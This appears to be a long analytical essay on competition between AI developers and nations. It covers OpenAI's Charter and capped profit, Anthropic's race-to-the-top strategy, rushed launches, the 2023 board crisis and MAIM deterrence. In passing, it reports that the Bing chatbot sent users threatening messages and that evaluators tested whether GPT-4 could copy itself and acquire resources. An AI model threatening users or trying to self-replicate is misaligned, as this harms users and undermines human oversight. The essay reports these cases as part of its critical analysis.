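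The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a project was close enough to building AGI, whether it was safe enough, and whether it had the right values. From 2019 the nonprofit's board had the final say. That March, three of its eight members were employees of the company that would have to stand aside. The board also had wide discretion in interpreting "value-aligned". In 2018 the most likely leader was DeepMind, and months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had feared a dictatorship under its head.

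The promise to step aside still had some force, because employees and outsiders could cite it against the company. A developer that wanted only power or profit would also have had little reason to write it down. But no other developer had to promise OpenAI the same thing. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which gave the company a reason to race until the trigger was met. OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

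### How the capped profit worked

By early 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, supercomputers and staff. In a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI admitted it had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit and feared that an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up the mission. OpenAI (2019) softened this in the version it published on 11 March, writing that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Its solution was to create OpenAI LP, a company that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees but was controlled by the original nonprofit's board.

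Suppose an investor puts in an amount I, the agreed cap is m times that amount, and without a cap the stake would eventually pay V. The investor receives

min(V, m × I),

and the nonprofit receives whatever is left. For the first investors m was 100. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap would take effect only after a return of $1 billion. If that stake would have paid $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. At the same rate $1 billion could return at most $100 billion. (The larger sum is only an illustration. Microsoft did invest $1 billion later that year, but it was not among the first-round investors that OpenAI named.)

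OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples and negotiated each multiple separately. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, and news reports in 2023 said it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI has since abolished the cap.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that OpenAI capped returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A cap can have this effect when the possible returns exceed it. Suppose a cautious plan is sure to return 50 times the investment, while a reckless one has a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 100 times the investment on average, twice as much as the cautious one. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 10 on average, so the investor prefers the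 cautious plan. But if the choice is between a sure return of 5 times and a 10% chance of 100 times, the reckless plan still has the higher average return, with or without the cap. The cap could therefore make investors less willing to take AGI-sized gambles, while leaving ordinary commercial pressure unchanged.

Other rules dealt with that pressure. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company, and members with stakes could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the Charter came before their returns. Irpan (2020), an AI researcher, picked out the same points in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. In the partnership agreement, quoted in its *Form 990* for 2020, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that the company might never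 make a profit.

OpenAI's capped-profit structure allowed investors to earn up to a hundred times their investment, a return that donations rarely offer. TechCrunch reported worries that the change might make OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups. The cap also did not address concentrated control. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff, and a small board would control the organisation that received the rest.

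That spring, Altman was asked how OpenAI would make money during a conversation with the journalist Connie Loizos at an investors' event, recounted by the AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group critical of the industry. He said that OpenAI had never made any revenue, had no plans to make any and had no idea how it might one day do so. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but he was serious. In its March announcement, OpenAI had expressed the same idea more soberly, saying it hoped to decide how to create a return only after it had created safe AGI.

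A company that put revenue first in the usual sense would have had a better answer. Even so, the plan made AGI the way to get paid, which gave investors and staff with stakes a financial reason to want it soon. The plan also depended on investors being willing to wait while costs grew. By October, Vanian (2019) had called Microsoft's $1 billion petty cash compared with what the company would need, in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

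### Anthropic and the race to the top

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that the "moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool, and that leading by example could keep other developers honest. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic on a more developed version of the same idea.

Under this theory, a laboratory must succeed commercially before it can influence its rivals. Without customers or a rich parent, it cannot pay for the largest models, and rivals have less reason to copy a laboratory that has fallen behind. A laboratory at the frontier can adopt a responsible practice and wait for competition to spread it. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. Amodei (2026) describes how this works in recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate joins because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.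 After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

In the 2013 model, a precaution only slows a team down. In Amodei's theory, it can also bring recruits, sales or a better reputation, and self-interested rivals will copy it if they gain more than they lose. This should work best for practices that require little sacrifice and that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety policy. It should work less well for practices that require a large sacrifice, such as holding back a finished model for months, and hardly at all for work that nobody outside the company notices. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He doesn't name the practices in that passage, and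 a competitor that is interested in a practice may be far from adopting it.

### The case that careful entrants speed the field

Critics object that even a careful new lab intensifies the race, because it bids for researchers and chips, publishes results that others can use, and gives its rivals another reason to hurry. The 2013 model mostly supports this objection, but it leaves out the spread of good practices between labs, which is the benefit Amodei claims.

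In January 2018, Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply it on a far larger scale.

The release of ChatGPT in 2022 may be the clearest case of a company's beliefs about a rival affecting when it released a product. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. If the account is right, Anthropic's restraint did not slow the field, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic would do. The account is second-hand and concerns a single decision.

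Amodei concedes much of the objection. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in managing this tension. He replies that the company's record still justifies the strategy, and that it has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. To the extent that this happened, it is real evidence about motive. It is weaker evidence that the strategy worked, because Amodei's own test is whether the total risk is lower than it would have been without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

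He also says that stopping AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Altman had reasoned the same way about Google in 2015. The weakness in both arguments is that they depend on somebody else building the technology anyway, and each new laboratory that accepts the reasoning makes that more likely.

The race to the top also works less well for slowing development. A company can copy a rival's safety policy without falling behind, but it may fall behind if it copies a rival's decision to slow down. In the same essay, Amodei calls for legislation to limit the pace of development, which would bind companies whether or not they followed Anthropic's example.

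## ChatGPT and the contest to release first, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for the next two years AI companies competed through a series of public launches. The models are now obsolete, but the launches matter historically because they include the first well-reported cases of one company changing its plans in response to another.

### A chatbot in two weeks

For most of 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, a language model much stronger than anything it had released. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a free chatbot, running on an older model, in two weeks. The order confused some of them, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023). Inside Retail, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI had considered launching an assistant together with GPT-4 in March 2023. Rumours about Anthropic's chatbot then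 led Altman to order a launch as quickly as possible.

Mallaby's book is therefore no longer the only source for the story of the rumour, although the accounts may share anonymous sources. If the story is right, OpenAI moved its launch forward by more than three months because of a competitor that had released nothing.

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race", and he called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Claude came out in March 2023, after the race had begun. Anthropic held back alone and lost customers as a result, which supports its account. But Amodei gave this explanation more than three years later, when a reputation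 for restraint was valuable, and a young company may also have had practical reasons to wait.

In October 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to follow through. The brief treated the delayed release of Claude as a signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid frantic corner-cutting, but the signal seems not to have reached OpenAI in time.

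### What the launch did to everyone else

Google had the technology to release a chatbot before OpenAI did. It had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and had built conversational models. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) attributes Google's hesitation partly to fear of public anxiety and bad press. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Google had fired an engineer who publicly claimed that one of its chatbots was sentient.

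Google had been cautious out of concern for its standing, but after ChatGPT's release the same concern made it hurry. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" in December and reportedly pulled teams off existing projects to build AI products, according to Android Authority. In January, The New York Times reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take in releasing AI.

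Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in Google's advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

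The reports that Google reassigned teams and tolerated more risk are good evidence that it was reacting to a rival, but they don't show when it would have released a chatbot if ChatGPT had never appeared. Nearly all the evidence from these years has the same limitation, because it consists of people's accounts of single launches with no comparison case.

Rivals felt the pressure in several ways, some better documented than others. The most visible was the loss of users. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that ChatGPT had a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, distrusted the larger number because it came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. He preferred the figure of 30 million, which Roose got from people with knowledge of the data.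 Either number would have alarmed a company that depended on search advertising.

Users also supply data. To teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse, OpenAI used mainly prompts from its own users, with their consent, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A company without users has to invent such prompts or pay people to write them. This advantage doesn't seem to have lasted, since Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* reports that the lead had changed hands many times by three years after ChatGPT's release.

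Microsoft put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Merchant attributes part of the rush to the state of the technology industry, which had just lost its cheap credit and had not had a hit product in years. After ChatGPT, investors knew what they wanted to fund. In October 2024 they valued OpenAI at $157 billion, about 46 times its annualised revenue of $3.4 billion. A rival with no product to show would have had more trouble attracting that money, even if its research was as good.

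There is less evidence on recruitment. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nadella asked the head of Microsoft Research why the company had a research division at all when OpenAI had built its model with 250 people. He also told his researchers to stop trying to build their own large models, according to one senior scientist, and some of them quit. A successful launch can therefore lead researchers at another company to quit before anyone offers them a job.

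None of these pressures depends on a belief that AGI is near, and ordinary commercial competition was enough to move the release dates. Google had a search business to protect, and Microsoft had a chance to take some of that business. According to Willison's reading of Roose, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged.

### Six months with GPT-4

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launching GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. One reason it gave in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* was its concern that "racing dynamics" might lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. By OpenAI's own figures, the work led GPT-4 to answer requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

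In April 2025, OpenAI staff and outside testers told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities had come to light only after two months, according to a summary by TechBriefly (2025), so a shorter review might have missed them. They also complained that OpenAI was by then giving testers only days. GPT-4's six-month review still left gaps. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found that GPT-4 could not effectively copy itself and acquire resources, but it had only early versions to test and couldn't train them further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final model, but launched GPT-4 without waiting for them.

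OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI went ahead without the extra delay. These forecasts are the closest thing to a comparison case from this period, because the forecasters considered the same model with a different release date. But the forecasts are predictions, OpenAI called the method experimental, and it did not publish the size of the expected effect.

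By then the public had already used GPT-4. On the day of the launch, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on the model for five weeks. In that time the chatbot had sent users threatening messages, and Microsoft had responded by limiting the length of conversations. OpenAI's caution about its own product did not protect people who used the one Microsoft had rushed out.

### The argument for releasing early

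*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published between the launches of Bing and GPT-4, argued for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger systems. It argued that releasing weak systems first gives people and institutions time to understand them, adjust the economy and write regulations, and lets developers find faults while they still do little harm. The alternative is to build in secret and release something very powerful all at once, with "one shot to get it right". OpenAI acknowledged that the balance could shift, for example if releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". It promised to change its plans significantly in that case, but did not specify how it would recognise that this had happened.

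The Bing chatbot supports OpenAI's side fairly well. It behaved in ways its makers had not foreseen, but nobody came to harm, and Microsoft quickly corrected the worst behavior.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the argument doesn't support what OpenAI was doing. In his view, a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system and wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. Bing's chatbot came out 69 days after ChatGPT, and GPT-4 came out 35 days after that. OpenAI had released GPT-2 more slowly, in stages over nine months in 2019. A critic quoted in The Decoder regards that staged release as iterative deployment too.

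Alexander's larger complaint was that harmless chatbots "burn timeline". If popular chatbots speed up the field so that superintelligence arrives in 2031 instead of 2043, safety researchers have eight years to work instead of twenty. The two dates are forecasts from the site Metaculus, made before and after the recent advances, and Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

He also reconstructed the best case for hurrying, which is stronger than the one OpenAI published. A careful developer with a two-year lead can use that lead only once, by slowing down until its rivals catch up. It should keep the lead until just before dangerous systems arrive, because two extra years of safety research are worth more when researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. A second argument is that if developers find the efficient methods early, later progress will depend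 on buying enormous computers. That is slow and easy to notice, so AI is less likely to leap suddenly from slightly above human level to far above it. Finally, an early accident that frightens everyone without killing many people might make a truce possible while there is still time.

The argument that relies on a company's lead fails if the lead doesn't last. Alexander wrote that OpenAI thought it was pulling ahead, but that at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. All the arguments also depend on companies becoming cautious just when they have the most to lose from it.

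Releases also draw in money and competitors, as the months after ChatGPT showed. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, managing director Sarah Myers West called the result a "race to the bottom" in which products appear before anyone fully understands them. OpenAI can still claim that faults surface early, but its claim that society gets time to adapt is much weaker. Adaptation depends on the gaps between releases, and a developer with close rivals doesn't choose those gaps alone, so iterative deployment would work best for a monopolist.

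### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the developers couldn't arrange one quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading developer agreed to pause.

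Few of the signatories ran laboratories that would have had to stop, and those who did could not bind the others. Outsiders could not see what a company was training, so nobody could have verified a pause. The threshold also favored OpenAI's rivals. Only OpenAI was known to have a model as strong as GPT-4, so the others could have kept training up to that level and given up almost nothing, while OpenAI, the leader in the terms of the 2013 model, paused and gave up its lead.

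Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. The company may therefore have met the letter's terms for part of the six months without committing to them. Musk set up a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter. These responses and the letter's failure leave unclear whether the developers were cynical or whether several would have welcomed a joint pause but none would go first.

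Governments did not impose a moratorium. That summer the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models for safety, but the companies could still decide when to release them.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's structure was also supposed to restrain the company, since the nonprofit's board could overrule investors. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in TechYes). By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

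Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no board seat. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, changed sides. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, described the staff that week as a model of unity. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. In the end, three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

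The board used its legal power to overrule everyone, but it could not keep the company running without its researchers, and competition for researchers meant they could work elsewhere. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker if no rival had been able to employ 700 people at once and supply them with chips. The race therefore limited the board even though no competitor had a say in its decisions.

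The episode is an imperfect test of mission against money. The directors cited Altman's lack of candour and gave staff little further explanation. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees may have sided with Altman out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly, as well as to protect the value of their shares.

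The competition to look safest had also reached OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, a director, had co-written the CSET brief, and The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her that it criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic. Reuters reported that during the crisis the board approached Anthropic about a merger and Amodei declined. This was probably the closest OpenAI has come to its Charter's idea of joining a rival instead of racing it.

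### GPT-4o and the departures

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could also handle speech and images. The launch was the first major chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told The Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted.

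OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already passed. This precaution was sensible, but it also meant that OpenAI would have kept the launch date even if the results were bad.

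The six months given for GPT-4 covered all the safety research and revision on that model, while the week given for GPT-4o covered one set of tests, and other safety work went on outside it. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that testing time collapsed. There is better evidence that a rival influenced the schedule. GPT-4o came out on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that OpenAI's executives had wanted to release the model before Google's event, which would mean they compressed a safety test to gain a few days of attention.

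Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI moved their team's members to other parts of the company. William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". In June a group of current and former employees called for more transparency and protection for whistle-blowers in a letter covered by *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024). By late September more than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*.

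These people had seen the work from inside, and some of them risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that gradual progress could still end in domination, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Leike's position was more mixed, since he joined Anthropic, a competitor. Many of the people who left that year never mentioned safety. The testimony is good evidence that staff felt rushed, but it can't establish that more time would have revealed a danger that the tests missed.

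In June Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Merchant sees the company as the culmination of an "AI safety arms race", in which each new entrant presents itself as the safest developer.

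## Governments adopt the race and the claim that the winner controls the century, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would settle the balance of power between states, so the United States had to build it before China did. Since ChatGPT's release, the race had mostly been a contest among companies for users, money and staff. In the thirteen months after the essay, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a commission that advises the US Congress and finally the White House described the race as a contest between nations.

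### From companies to countries

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's central claim that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also wanted an American lead for the sake of safety. A country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead for safety research, like the careful company in Alexander's 2023 argument, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

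That July Altman made a similar case in The Washington Post, under the headline "Who will control the future of AI?" He wrote that a democratic vision of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one, and he repeated Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In 2015 Altman had wanted to keep AGI from Google, but he now described the rival as an authoritarian state, which put OpenAI and Google on the same side.

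Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty, but it also proposes a strategy for democracies, which he called an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary hardware from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union's collapse left democracies without a serious rival.

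These proposals reveal little about what the two men wanted, because a developer that feared an authoritarian victory would make the same requests as one that wanted the government's help with its business. Altman asked for more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed anyway, and keeping chips from China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman thought that the recommendation had not yet changed American policy much, and that most politicians in Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China. That is a different goal, because a country can lead in chips, software and industry without trying to be first to superintelligence.

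In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the company spent considerably less on R1, and used much less infrastructure, than American developers needed for their best models. The best-known cost figure, under $6 million, covers only the final training run of R1's base model, not earlier research. Financial markets fell, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

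People drew opposite lessons from R1. Those who already believed in a national race concluded that China was close behind and America had to hurry. But R1 was also evidence against the idea that the winner would control anything for long, because a rival with fewer chips had built something similar to a leading American product within months.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, its action plan for AI. It promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", speed up construction of data centres and power supplies, and export American chips and models together. Its stated reason was that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. That prize is mainly a market one, with military strength following from it, and a country could win it without being first to superintelligence. The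 administration used the language of a race but did not clearly share Aschenbrenner's belief in a single finishing line.

The US government's later conduct was also mixed. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not raced consistently. A government that expected the next few years to settle the century would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up. Yet in September 2026, Trump still proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

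### How a small lead is supposed to become lasting control

The argument that the winner will control the century has roughly four steps. AI systems take over AI research, the country where this happens first pulls further ahead, it turns its larger lead into military or economic superiority, and it uses that superiority to stop anyone from catching up. If, to use invented numbers, each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 24%. Odds like these help explain why the two sides misunderstand each other, because a sceptic can think every step more likely than not and still reject the conclusion, while a hawk can accept the same odds and think a one-in-four chance of domination is well worth racing to prevent.

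The claim that AI will automate AI research has the most support. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These were opinions about a transition that none of the respondents had seen. AI agents that write code have since become important in AI engineering, but research still needs someone to choose the experiments and find the chips to run them on.

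It is less clear that automation makes a lead grow. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote that automation might give the first nation "an expanding lead in both defensive and offensive power". But followers copy. Let x be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower, a the rate at which the lead feeds its own growth, and c the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying. Then

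dx/dt = (a − c)x,

and the lead grows only if a is greater than c. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.7 a year, the lead halves about every three and a half years. If automation raises a to 0.9 and leaves c unchanged, the lead doubles in the same time.

Automation would probably also raise c, since a follower can use AI to help it copy. The leader can lower c by keeping its best model for internal use, because nobody can distil a model they can't query, but a rival could still steal it. Katzke and Futerman think a capable state might obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, despite strict security. The Soviet Union, after all, obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme secrecy may deter talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could destroy it.

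Even if the lead grows, it is decisive against another great power only if it overcomes nuclear weapons, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it must also arrive suddenly. If military strength improves gradually, rivals can keep up by building their own systems, or see what is coming and interfere. According to AI Frontiers, the weapons that might bring such an advantage include AI-guided cyberattacks, new drones, better missile defences and electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics.

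Most of these weapons need factories, materials, tests and trained crews as well as good designs, so a superintelligence that designed a perfect missile defence would still have to get it built. Cyberattacks are the main exception because software needs no factory, which makes them the most likely route from a lead in AI to a sudden military advantage. AI might also strengthen the other side's deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite an argument that it could make nuclear weapons harder to destroy in some respects. They also relay the view that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against ruling the danger out, but it gives no more reason to expect a decisive victory than a surprising failure.

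Economic superiority has its own bottlenecks, because companies have to buy a new technology, reorganise their work around it and train people to use it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years, when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through the economy. If this is right, a country that gets AGI second but uses it widely could end up ahead of one that got it first. But AGI might speed up adoption by doing some of the reorganising itself, especially in work that people already do on computers.

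The claim that the winner's advantage would last is the hardest part of the argument to defend. In 1991 the United States was far ahead of every rival, and a generation later it is worried about losing to China. To hold its lead for longer, the winner would need drastic measures of the kind Arbel and Tokson list, and it would have to keep control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman see a contradiction here. A lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely quickly, but rapid improvement also leaves the least time to work out how to control the result. Slow progress would make the system easier to control but would also give rivals time to copy it.

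### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might try to stop the leader before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based a proposal on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

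Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence disables the project before it succeeds, rather than threatening to retaliate afterwards. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Since each government expects the others to do this, none has much reason to try for sole control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation would arise naturally, but that governments would have to keep it stable. They want rivals to communicate, be able to verify each other's activities, prepare means of sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians.

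The decision to attack can be written as a comparison. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would give it dominance, s the chance that sabotage stops it, L the loss from being dominated and C the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. A state that cares only about these things attacks if

q × s × L > C.

With L = 100, C = 20 and s = 0.5, it attacks once q rises above 0.4. At that threshold there is still a 60% chance that the project would not have given the rival dominance. A greater fear of losing lowers the threshold, so it would attack on weaker evidence.

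AI Frontiers focuses on how badly states would estimate q. They can count chips and data centres, but R1 was evidence that better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer of them. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid to build superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design that mattered much more. States would have to watch dozens of sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than anyone could confirm it. Spying could itself cause trouble, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

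Some doubt that governments would act even if they knew about a rival's project. Critics of MAIM, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suspect that powerful states lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures in time. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, although they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, examines how the proposal would have to change to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. One condition is a red line that rivals can monitor and enforce early enough. If sabotage delays a project by only a few months, the threat is a much weaker deterrent.

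*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, replies that national security officials will understand the stakes. It adds that a state may fear a rival's failure as much as its success. If AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, nobody may be able to control the results, and even the racing state's allies would have reason to object. This answers part of the criticism, because a government can want a rival's project stopped without believing that the rival would come to dominate the world. But it still needs to know that the project exists and have a way to stop it.

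Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and two of them have also proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Their model is the Cold War, when developments in each superpower's forces made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A government could not fully pursue both this strategy and that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want data centres that a rival can hit cleanly. Resilience makes an attack less tempting, but it also protects a state that is bidding for dominance.

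### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the hawks' premises for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if these premises hold, racing is a terrible plan.

If winning the race would give a decisive advantage, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence and be willing to risk war to stop it. Only three things could prevent this. China might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Chinese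 spying adds to the American problem, because it either lets China keep pace or, if it fails, gives China more reason to attack.

Even if the United States avoided war, it would still have to control the AI it built and remain a democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of America that America had over China. This would make a coup far more likely, so an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. A democracy's victory would not make lasting control any safer if only a handful of people held it.

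Rational states may still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If it considers a Chinese system as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will race. But if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, for instance by inspecting Chinese data centres, it would do better to hold back.

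They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The payoffs for one state, with the numbers Katzke and Futerman chose, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
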